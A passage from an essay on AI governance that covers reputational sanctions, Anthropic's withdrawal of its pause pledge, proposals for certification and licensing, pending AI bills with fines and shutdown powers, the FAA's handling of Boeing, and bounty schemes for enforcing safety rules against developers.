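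Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, tested this explanation on British companies. Britain suited the test because, between 2001 and early 2011, its financial regulators normally announced a case only once, after finishing it and setting the penalty. In America, news of a case may emerge over several years, which makes it hard to know which fall in the share price to count. British investors also rarely sued, so the announcement usually gave the full amount the company would have to pay.

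The researchers began with 341 enforcement cases, of which 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 28 because news of the case had already come out, and another 15 because the compensation was unclear, the company had changed owners or other news broke at the same time. That left 40 cases. In 26 of them, the harm was to customers or investors, such as from selling unsuitable mortgages. The other 14 involved harm to third parties, such as from breaking rules against money laundering.

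| Average, as a share of the company's value | All 40 cases | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share value over three days | −1.68% | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.27% | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Estimated reputational loss | 1.41% | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

Overall, the reputational loss was about nine times the average fine, or five times fines and compensation together. But all of it came from cases that hurt customers or investors. When the victims were third parties, shares rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Armour and colleagues suggest investors may have been relieved that the regulator hadn't found something worse.

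Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a small penalty for harming outsiders. When the researchers put most of the excluded cases back in, the average fall after harm to customers or investors also shrinks, from 2.62 per cent to 1.32 per cent with 80 cases. The difference between the two kinds of victim remains, and it fits the American findings on fraud and pollution.

### What this implies for AI

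The AI disasters that people fear most, such as an engineered pandemic, would mainly hurt outsiders. If a developer worth $1 trillion suffered the average reputational loss found in the British study, it would lose $23 billion after harming its own customers but nothing beyond the fine after harming outsiders. The $23 billion is more than the $20 billion stake needed to deter a shortcut worth $200 million that makes a failure 2 percentage points more likely, if half of all failures lead to forfeiture. It is probably too high an estimate for such a large company, because bigger companies in the British sample tended to lose a smaller share of their value. Even so, reputation may already discourage developers from selling models that lose their customers' data, while doing little to discourage sales of models that help attack somebody else. A VoxEU column by the team that ran the British study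 concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties.

One good reason to think AI might be different is that customers can learn about the product from the harm it does to others. A paint factory's customers learn nothing about its paint when it poisons a river, but if an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers, its developer's customers learn something about what it might do in their own. An AI catastrophe would also be far worse than the typical case in these studies, and customers might leave out of disgust or fear. Neither argument applies well to a broken promise that hasn't yet hurt anyone, because customers may never hear about it.

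### Promises that are hard to check

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on how well its public disclosures showed it was keeping eight of these promises. The average score was 52 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 per cent. Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

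A zero doesn't prove that a company left its models unprotected. It might have had good security and said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. But customers can't tell either, so a company that breaks its promise may look the same to them as one that quietly keeps it.

When critics do accuse a developer of breaking a particular promise, it usually has an answer:

- **OpenAI.** In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't.
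- **Google.** In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.
- **xAI.** The company missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final safety framework, which it published that August. In July, it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results.

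Of the three, only xAI's missed deadline is simple enough for an ordinary customer to judge. The argument about OpenAI depends on how one reads a few words in a technical document that OpenAI itself wrote. A customer who wants a good coding assistant is unlikely to study it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's case is easier to follow, because the company made a clear promise and then openly withdrew it.

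In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous ones. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever it couldn't take the precautions required for the level its models had reached, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote on how to classify models, it said that a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable.

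Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that takes part in the company's governance. The company expected most amendments to be "incremental", such as adding a new safety level. It might loosen the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, it would consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as it could.

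The promise was an important part of how Anthropic presented itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and stressed that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. A later version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to regulate. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), dated March, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

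Some Anthropic staff made the commitment sound even firmer. Much of the evidence comes from *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long critique by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. It quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. (In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens.) When somebody complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes".

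Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic could never move them. Drake Thomas, another employee, was more apologetic, writing that the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement".

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

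Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now mostly recommendations for the industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" on its own. It will follow some of them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

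The company has replaced its promise to pause with a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. It also promises a risk report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers.

The main reason Anthropic gave for the change was competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models, and denied that the change was a U-turn.

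Anthropic (2026) adds that the old danger thresholds proved much vaguer than it had expected. Its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. A company that can't tell whether its models have crossed a threshold will struggle to persuade governments and competitors to stop there.

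The company also concluded that it might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the world's most capable hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could technically have kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Thomas, who supports the new version, also thinks the old approach distorted the company's incentives.

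### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic changed the policy openly, with its board's approval, before reaching the levels at which it thought the old one would become unworkable. In that sense, it withdrew a promise rather than secretly breaking one. But the change wasn't incremental, and the company didn't say it faced the sort of extreme emergency it had described in 2023. People who relied on that description had good reason to expect the promise to last longer.

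Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic broke important promises and made it harder for anyone to trust AI companies in future. He still thanks the company for announcing this in advance, since breaking the promises silently just before a release would have been worse. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, which he calls "obviously unworkable", but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, said that the company was trying to work out which firm commitments would have the most influence. Habryka replied that commitments aren't firm if a company is experimenting with them.

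The argument that a pause would have been a mistake doesn't easily answer these criticisms. If a developer keeps its promises only when it still agrees with them, outsiders gain little from them. A builder who deposits $20,000 as a guarantee of finishing a house can't get it back by explaining that finishing no longer makes sense. Anthropic, however, could change what would count as a failure, and only the risk to its reputation discouraged it from doing so.

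The theory also suggests why that cost wasn't enough. A reputation is valuable because of the business it will bring in later, but a long pause might have lost Anthropic much of that same business. Suppose its future profits were worth $100 billion, and a pause would hand $80 billion of them to competitors. Pausing would be the better choice only if breaking the promise cost it more than $80 billion, or four-fifths of its future profits. So a reputation can enforce promises that cost little compared with those profits, but probably not a promise to give up most of them. It is better suited to enforcing the promise of risk reports, because they cost the company little and anybody can see whether one is late.

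### The share offering and the training delay

Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in February 2026, so researchers can't look for a reputational penalty in its share price as they did with the British companies.

Its initial public offering nine months later, on 19 November, was the biggest ever, the Associated Press reported. The shares cost $83 each and rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, according to Fortune.

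Withdrawing the pledge didn't ruin Anthropic, but nobody knows what its shares would have fetched if it had kept the pledge. Trust in the company might have fallen while growing demand for its models more than made up for the loss. Investors might even have paid more because the pledge was gone, since a long pause would have cost them money. The high price also doesn't show that reputation is worthless to Anthropic. Its customers may trust it for other reasons, such as the reliability of its products. Mowshowitz himself credits the company with standing up for its beliefs in a dispute with the American Department of War.

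On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued.

Anthropic may have been trying to win back trust, which would suggest that reputation works after all. But its leaders might also care about safety for its own sake, a motive missing from Klein and Leffler's model. They might have wanted to influence the laws that Amodei was proposing at the same time, or have thought that a short delay would cost the company little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong if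 Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week delay to one training run, while other research continued, probably doesn't meet that standard.

Showing that reputation holds a developer to its promises would require a case where the developer wanted to break a promise and could have profited from doing so, but kept it because it feared losing trust. Outsiders rarely learn of such cases because the company has no reason to publicize that it was tempted.

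### Staff, lawmakers and competitors

One could argue that reputation still matters even if most customers don't care about a safety framework, because the researchers a company wants to hire often do, and so do some lawmakers and other developers.

Staff are probably the most promising of these groups, because they can see things that customers can't. Thomas says that many people at Anthropic could follow early discussion of something like the new policy from January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it. A company also depends heavily on its best researchers, who could easily find work elsewhere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argues that Anthropic used its commitments to recruit people who worried about safety. Thomas agrees that the policy played some role in recruiting, but says the impression that Anthropic wouldn't advance AI capabilities played a larger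 one.

There is also some evidence that the pledge changed how the company worked internally. Anthropic says it motivated staff to build better systems for blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company activated these systems for the relevant models in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own account, but it is plausible because many teams had to cooperate on the work and a public promise gave them a common goal. It also fits the theory, because Anthropic could provide these safeguards at a reasonable cost.

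Once a company has hired the people it wanted, recruitment gives it less reason to keep its promise. Employees who joined because of the pledge can still leave, but Habryka points out that the senior ones had become extremely rich. Employees who resign in protest may give up unvested shares, and those who publicly criticize the company may lower the value of shares they already own. The people most likely to notice a broken promise therefore have a financial reason to accept it.

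Lawmakers can keep a promise in force after the company has dropped it. Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own helped to inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, which have begun to turn published frameworks into legal duties. But lawmakers copied the commitment to publish a framework much more readily than the promise to pause. Ó hÉigeartaigh also complains that Anthropic used its commitments to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider binding ones. If so, a good reputation helped to delay stronger rules. Thomas disputes this and says the aim was to make such rules easier to pass by showing that they worked.

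Other developers initially followed Anthropic's example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first policy, and some companies later built similar filters against biological weapons. This is better evidence of imitation than of punishment, and companies can also imitate a withdrawal. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's withdrawal to make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

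Public anger at broken promises may discourage companies from making them. One reader of Mowshowitz's critique complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for taking safety less seriously. People saw Anthropic's old policy as a set of hard commitments, and Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new one, counts that as a further reason to move away from such commitments. Mowshowitz answers that the anger was supposed to enforce them. Both may be right, in which case a developer that wants to protect its reputation should promise as little as its staff, customers and regulators will accept.

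## Can a licence, certificate or legal protection serve as the stake?

An authority can grant a company something valuable, such as a licence, a certificate or protection from lawsuits, and take it back if the company breaks the conditions. Nobody has to lock up money in advance. The authority can also write the conditions, whereas a company that stakes its reputation writes its own promises and can reduce its risk by promising less.

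A developer that breaks a condition has an expected loss of

chance of proof × chance of withdrawal × cost of withdrawal

The second term matters more here than for a bond. Whoever holds a forfeited bond only has to keep the money, whereas an authority that withdraws a licence may cut off millions of customers, perhaps including parts of the government. The authority could therefore decide not to act even when it has all the proof it needs.

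Some privileges are so valuable that even a tiny chance of losing them should deter a developer from skipping a test. If losing the right to sell AI would cost a developer $500 billion, a 1 in 2,500 chance of losing it cancels out the $200 million saved by skipping the test. But managers have to believe that chance is real, and they may reasonably treat it as zero if no authority has ever closed a company for skipping a test.

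### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

Ball proposes a more modest privilege, protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of a developer's models. A government commission would license private bodies to certify developers and audit them once a year.

The developer could lose this protection in three ways:

- The private body could revoke it because the developer no longer met its standards.
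- The commission could revoke the private body's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. Every developer that the body had certified would then lose protection.
- A court could find that the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, in which case the protection would not apply.

Ball's outline gives developers no hearing or appeal before a revocation. Because a victim can start the case, the court's exception doesn't depend on an official's willingness to punish the company, but it only helps after somebody has been harmed.

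Ball's main argument for the shield is that AI will be as basic to the economy as electricity or the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster can't sue the phone company. He also thinks that without the shield, judges and juries with no AI expertise would end up writing its safety standards, and that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months. The shield would be narrow, and a developer would still be liable if its own model escaped during testing and began defrauding people.

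A developer that ignores misuse may have to compensate the victims, but certification would let it avoid this by satisfying an auditor. If the auditor does a poor job, the developer may take less care than it would without certification. Victims would often bear the loss, because a criminal who misuses a model is unlikely to be able to pay for the damage. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the shield to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, the developer could lose the shield, or courts could presume that it took reasonable care unless the victims showed otherwise.

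The stake is also smaller than the value of the legal shield, because a developer that loses its certificate no longer has to pay to meet the standards that came with it. Suppose the shield saves a developer $300 million a year in expected lawsuits, and the standards cost $200 million a year to meet. Losing the certificate for good would then cost the developer only $100 million a year, which is worth $2 billion today at 5 per cent interest. If the developer could save $200 million by ignoring the standards for a year, a 10 per cent chance of losing the certificate would be enough to deter it. But if the standards cost $280 million a year, the certificate is worth only $400 million, and the chance would have to be 70 per cent. Tougher standards therefore need much more reliable enforcement.

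Developers also choose whether to join, and the legal protection is worth most to those that expect the most lawsuits. A developer that expects few because its models are rarely misused might not join.

### Would developers avoid a lax certifier?

Developers would probably choose whichever private certifier asks least of them. Ball tries to prevent this with a rule that all of a certifier's clients lose their legal protection if it loses its licence. If Company B's model causes major harm after poor oversight, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and Company A, another client, loses its protection too. Both companies therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier they know to be lax. Ball calls the rule a "blunt instrument" and expects the commission to use it only after serious misconduct.

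The same bluntness could protect a bad certifier. Suppose five developers dominate the market and four of them use the same private certifier. Revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong, and the commission might decide that this would do more damage than letting the certifier continue. Developers could foresee this and choose the largest certifier because its licence would be less likely to be revoked. The commission could reduce the problem by limiting how many leading developers one certifier may have as clients, or by giving innocent clients a few months to find another certifier.

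The certifier would risk only its future fees, which may not deter a body that can earn a lot quickly by being lenient. Legislators could also require it to post a bond that would compensate victims if its negligence were discovered.

### Private regulators and California's SB 813

Ball took much of the idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, companies must choose one of several government-licensed private regulators, though they can switch. In the passages Ball quotes, these regulators could write requirements, monitor companies and penalize violations.

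A developer has more at stake under this system because it can't opt out. A developer that no licensed regulator would accept presumably couldn't operate. But developers have the right to switch regulators, so one that expects a penalty could move to a more lenient regulator first. The old regulator would need the power to finish its investigation after the developer had left.

In 2025, California considered a voluntary scheme like Ball's. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. As introduced, it gave the developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. The attorney general could have revoked a body's designation if, for example, the body lost its independence from the industry or certified a model that then caused significant harm. The bill stalled in the state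 Senate that year.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, also relies on government-licensed private bodies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier discussion draft of the bill that also covered matters such as workforce development.

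Under the bill, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risks enough that its models' expected benefits outweighed those risks. It would report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at least every six months.

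The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence after finding, among other things, that the verifier was no longer independent of the industry, that its methods were obsolete or that models it had verified fell short of the standard. In the last case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but it may also lead them to report trivial ones, since each report could help them keep their licence if something later goes wrong.

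The developer has much less to lose. If its verifier loses its licence, the developer has to hire another, but it doesn't lose legal protection as it would under Ball's scheme, because the bill doesn't offer any. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers that break the verification rules. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal, supports the arrangement because verifiers would compete to improve their methods and the government could remove one whose work proved inadequate.

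The bill also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current registration. A developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day. To register, a developer must pay a fee and submit its names, addresses, owners and contacts. Safety isn't a condition of registration, so registration isn't a licence and gives the developer no reason to be more careful.

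LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement remained hard to reach and President Trump still opposed regulation. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### How fines compare

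The AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois give developers no licence or legal protection to lose. They cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law both allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's legislature had approved maximums ten times as high in June 2025, before negotiations with the governor.

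The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require leading developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Developers could be fined up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

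One way to compare these sums is by how long a developer would take to earn them. The two developers below are hypothetical. One has $500 million in annual revenue, roughly where several of the rules begin to apply, and the other has $50 billion.

| Maximum penalty | Time to earn it at $500 million a year | Time to earn it at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation in New York: $1 million | 18 hours | 11 minutes |
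| Later violations in New York: $3 million | 2 days | 32 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act: $1 million for each day | 18 hours | 11 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act: $2 million for each day | 35 hours | 21 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order: $10 million for each day | 7 days | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying a shutdown: $20 million for each day | 15 days | 3 hours 30 minutes |

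The daily fines could ruin the smaller company within weeks, but the larger one could pay even the highest fine out of each day's revenue. The fines accumulate, but at $1 million a day, a violation with a 50 per cent chance of being proved would have to last 400 days before the expected fine matched a $200 million saving.

Linking fines to revenue would make them matter to companies of any size. Quartz reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called on Congress to adopt penalties based on a developer's global annual revenue that would rise with repeated violations. A fine of 1 per cent would cost the larger developer $500 million, enough to deter the $200 million shortcut if investigators could prove it half the time. The European Union's AI Act already allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models, or $1.5 billion for the same company.

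Anthropic also wanted the government to have the power to block or delay the release of dangerous models. For a developer whose new model will earn $10 billion a year, a 60-day delay costs about $1.6 billion in revenue. The government can therefore impose a large loss without collecting any money, but only if it is willing to hold back a product that many people want.

### How the aviation regulator treated Boeing

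Boeing is a good test of that willingness because the United States depends on it for airliners, exports and military aircraft. Boeing also had a kind of regulatory standing that AI developers might one day have. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees do inspections and approvals on its behalf. These employees used to issue airworthiness certificates, which each new plane needs before an airline can fly it.

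Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the model in March 2019, after many foreign regulators had already done so, and let it fly again in November 2020. In the meantime, it took away part of Boeing's delegated power:

| Date | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Took over issuing certificates for all new 737 MAX planes |
| February 2022 | Did the same for the 787, after problems with production quality |
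| January 2024 | Barred Boeing from making more than 38 of the 737 MAX a month, after a panel blew out of one in flight |
| September 2025 | Let Boeing issue certificates for both models again, in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | Raised the production limit to 42 a month |

So an authority can withdraw standing from a company its country relies on, and keep it withdrawn for almost six years. But the FAA acted only after hundreds of people had died, and it took away only a small part of Boeing's standing. Boeing could still build and sell planes, and it kept the rest of its delegated powers, which the FAA renewed in 2022 and 2025. The FAA's own inspectors could do the work that it took back, so airlines still received their planes.

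Losing the power to sign 737 MAX certificates doesn't seem to have been enough to make Boeing careful. The plane that lost its panel in January 2024 was only a few months old and had left the factory without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. By the time of the accident, the FAA had been issuing every 737 MAX certificate itself for more than four years, but its final check hadn't caught the missing bolts.

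The limit on production was probably a stronger incentive, at least once Boeing had recovered enough to reach it in 2025. If a plane brings in $50 million, building four more a month adds $200 million in monthly revenue. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of safety violations, which is less than the price of one plane. The limit also had a clear condition, since Boeing had to satisfy the FAA about quality before it could increase production.

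An AI regulator would find it harder to copy the FAA's approach. The FAA could replace Boeing's inspectors with its own because it already employed people who knew how to inspect a plane. A new AI office might have few staff able to repeat a developer's safety tests, and taking away the developer's right to test its own models would then stop its releases.

### Withdrawal for the wrong reasons

The American government has already acted against an AI developer it relies on. Lieu said that the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities. Quartz also reported that the government had added Anthropic to a national security blacklist, due to take effect later in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

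The blacklisting suggests a danger other than timidity. Anthropic faced a loss of standing because it wouldn't do something the government wanted, not because it broke a safety rule. If developers come to expect this, they will try to please officials, which may sometimes conflict with being careful. A privilege encourages safety only if the developer can be fairly sure of keeping it by behaving safely.

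The FRONTIER Act would limit the government's discretion to suspend or restrict AI models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could do so only after finding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a fresh finding. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order. It could also demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

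These safeguards make abuse less likely, but they also limit how well the power works as a stake. The Secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed, even if the developer created that danger by breaking its promises. A developer that skipped a required test wouldn't face suspension unless the model appeared to pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Smaller steps than a shutdown

An authority that would never close a whole company might still use smaller sanctions. A 60-day suspension of a model that earns $10 billion a year would deter a shortcut worth $200 million if the developer put the chance of suspension at 13 per cent. That is much higher than the 1 in 2,500 chance needed for a $500 billion loss, but a regulator could make it believable by suspending models.

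For a developer with a model of that size, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What the developer loses | What its customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Staff time and the cost of inspectors | Very little |
| No fast track for its next model | $2.5 billion in revenue, if release takes three months longer | Three months with the newer model |
| No new customers for the current model | Growth | Nothing, if they already use it |
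| 60-day suspension of the model | $1.6 billion in revenue | A tool they may depend on |
| Loss of permission to operate | Nearly the whole business | Everything they buy from the developer |

The second step may hurt the developer more than the fourth, but it harms customers much less, because they can keep using the older model. It would require the government to approve models before release, with faster approval for developers with a good record. Delaying the next model also makes sense as a penalty for rushing the last one, because the developer loses the time it gained.

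The AI Kill Switch Act has its own graduated scale. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, regulators could slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or order a complete shutdown, depending on how serious the threat was. That is sensible in an emergency, but a stake should also depend on what the developer did. A company that reports a dangerous flaw within an hour may need to suspend its model for as long as one that hid the flaw for a month. The company that hid it should lose something more, such as its fast track.

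An authority also has to be able to enforce the smaller steps. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, which is more than the $20 million daily fine for defying a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act. On revenue alone, the developer would be better off keeping the model running and paying the fine. The FRONTIER Act's fine is only $10 million per violation per day, but wilful violations would also be a crime, and executives may fear prison more than a fine that the company pays.

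A suspension cannot recall a model whose weights the developer has already published. The authority could still penalize the developer by holding back its next release, but that would not affect a developer with no plans for another model.

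## What can researchers, executives and grant holders be made to stake?

Fines, bonds and suspensions fall on the company, but the person who decides to skip a test may lose very little. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has posted a $20 billion bond that it forfeits if it breaks a promise to test. The executive in charge of a release owns $50 million of the company's shares and will earn a $5 million bonus if the model comes out on time, which is possible only if the test is skipped. Losing the bond would cut the company's value by 2 per cent, so the executive would lose $1 million. If investigators prove half of such breaches, skipping the test costs the company $10 billion on average, while the executive loses $500,000 on average and gains the $5 million bonus.

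The bond does expose the people at the very top to large losses. A founder with $20 billion of shares would lose $400 million, while a researcher with $2 million of shares would lose only $40,000.

A board or a government could put an individual's deferred pay, shares, research funding, professional licence or reputation at risk. Employees could also post cash bonds, though employers rarely ask for them. The threat of losing a licence works on doctors because they can't practise without one. AI researchers generally don't need a licence, so a government would have to start requiring one before it could threaten to revoke it. Reputation is also an uncertain stake, because a researcher who ignored a safety warning may still appeal to a rival company that wants to move fast.

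### Fine-insured bounties

The most radical proposal would put personal fines on researchers and pay their colleagues to inform on them. It comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who designed it for ordinary crime in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*. His scheme, now known as fine-insured bounties, works like this:

1. The law sets a fine and a bounty for each offence.
2. Everyone must carry insurance that can pay their fines, up to at least a few million dollars.
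3. Bounty hunters gather evidence and take suspects to court at their own expense. A hunter who wins a conviction collects the bounty.
4. The offender's insurer pays the fine, which helps to fund the bounty.
5. The insurer and the client agree in advance on the premium, on how closely the insurer may watch the client, and on what the client will suffer after a conviction. That could be a payment, or even prison.

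In a follow-up post, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson proposes setting the fine at roughly the harm from one more offence divided by the chance of catching it, plus the cost of enforcement. If an offence does $10 million of harm and hunters catch one offender in four, the fine is $40 million plus enforcement costs. The insurer then expects to pay at least $10 million for each offence its clients commit, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to prevent one.

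A person could in principle post a bond instead of buying insurance, but few individuals or start-ups can leave tens of millions of dollars idle, as Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* points out. Extinction Bounties is a website that promotes using Hanson's scheme against research that could wipe out humanity, with AI as its main example.

Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* proposes ruinous personal fines for people who develop prohibited AI and a reward for the first person to expose them. This is closer to a ban than to a safety bond. It suggests that today's models would be allowed and that training a more powerful one would probably be an offence. The hope is that researchers will change jobs because they can't trust their colleagues.

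Large projects would be the most exposed to informants. If each colleague has a 2 per cent chance of informing, and they decide independently, a researcher with ten colleagues has an 18 per cent chance of being reported by at least one of them. With a hundred colleagues, the chance is 87 per cent. Real colleagues don't decide independently, since they share loyalties and often believe in the project, so the chance for a close-knit team could be much lower.

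Insurers would add pressure even without a conviction. *The Forward* tells the story of a scientist whose insurer wants a quarter of her salary because it has evidence that her prospective employer cuts corners, though the evidence is too weak for a court. Other recruits face the same problem, and the company goes bankrupt. Suspicion alone could close a reckless company this way, but it could also close an innocent one, which would have no trial at which to clear its name.

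### Quiet deals and false accusations

A bounty hunter with good evidence may prefer to sell it to the offender. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* gives the example of a laboratory facing a $50 million fine, of which the hunter would receive $10 million. If the laboratory pays the hunter $15 million to stay silent, the hunter makes $5 million more than the bounty and the laboratory saves $35 million. Any price between $10 million and $50 million leaves both better off, and the public never learns about the model.

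Hanson replies that such deals are risky because the buyer can't be sure that nobody else has the evidence, or that the hunter won't demand more money later. The hunter might also be recording the conversation to use in court. But he concedes that when the fine is more than about three times the bounty, the law would have to prohibit these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. The fine in the laboratory example is above that threshold, at five times the bounty. A ban on contact would also stop hunters from warning an insurer that its client was about to do something dangerous, and for AI such warnings may be the most useful thing hunters could provide.

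The story in Extinction Bounties shows how tempting the deals are. It ends with a rumour that the insurer secretly sold its evidence to the failed company's founder for much more than it had paid.

Raising the bounty to match the fine would remove the room for a deal, but it creates another problem. A researcher could break the rule and have a friend report it, and the two of them could share the bounty while the insurer paid the fine. The insurer would have to write some punishment into the contract that money couldn't undo. Extinction Bounties already accepts jail for offenders who can't pay, in *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?*

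Rewards can also lead people to invent or provoke offences. In the 1750s, a London gang led by Stephen MacDaniel lured young men into a robbery and then collected the reward for convicting them. Extinction Bounties itself says that people might infiltrate a criminal operation to expose it for profit. An infiltrator in an AI company could encourage colleagues to start a forbidden training run, or start one on their computers.

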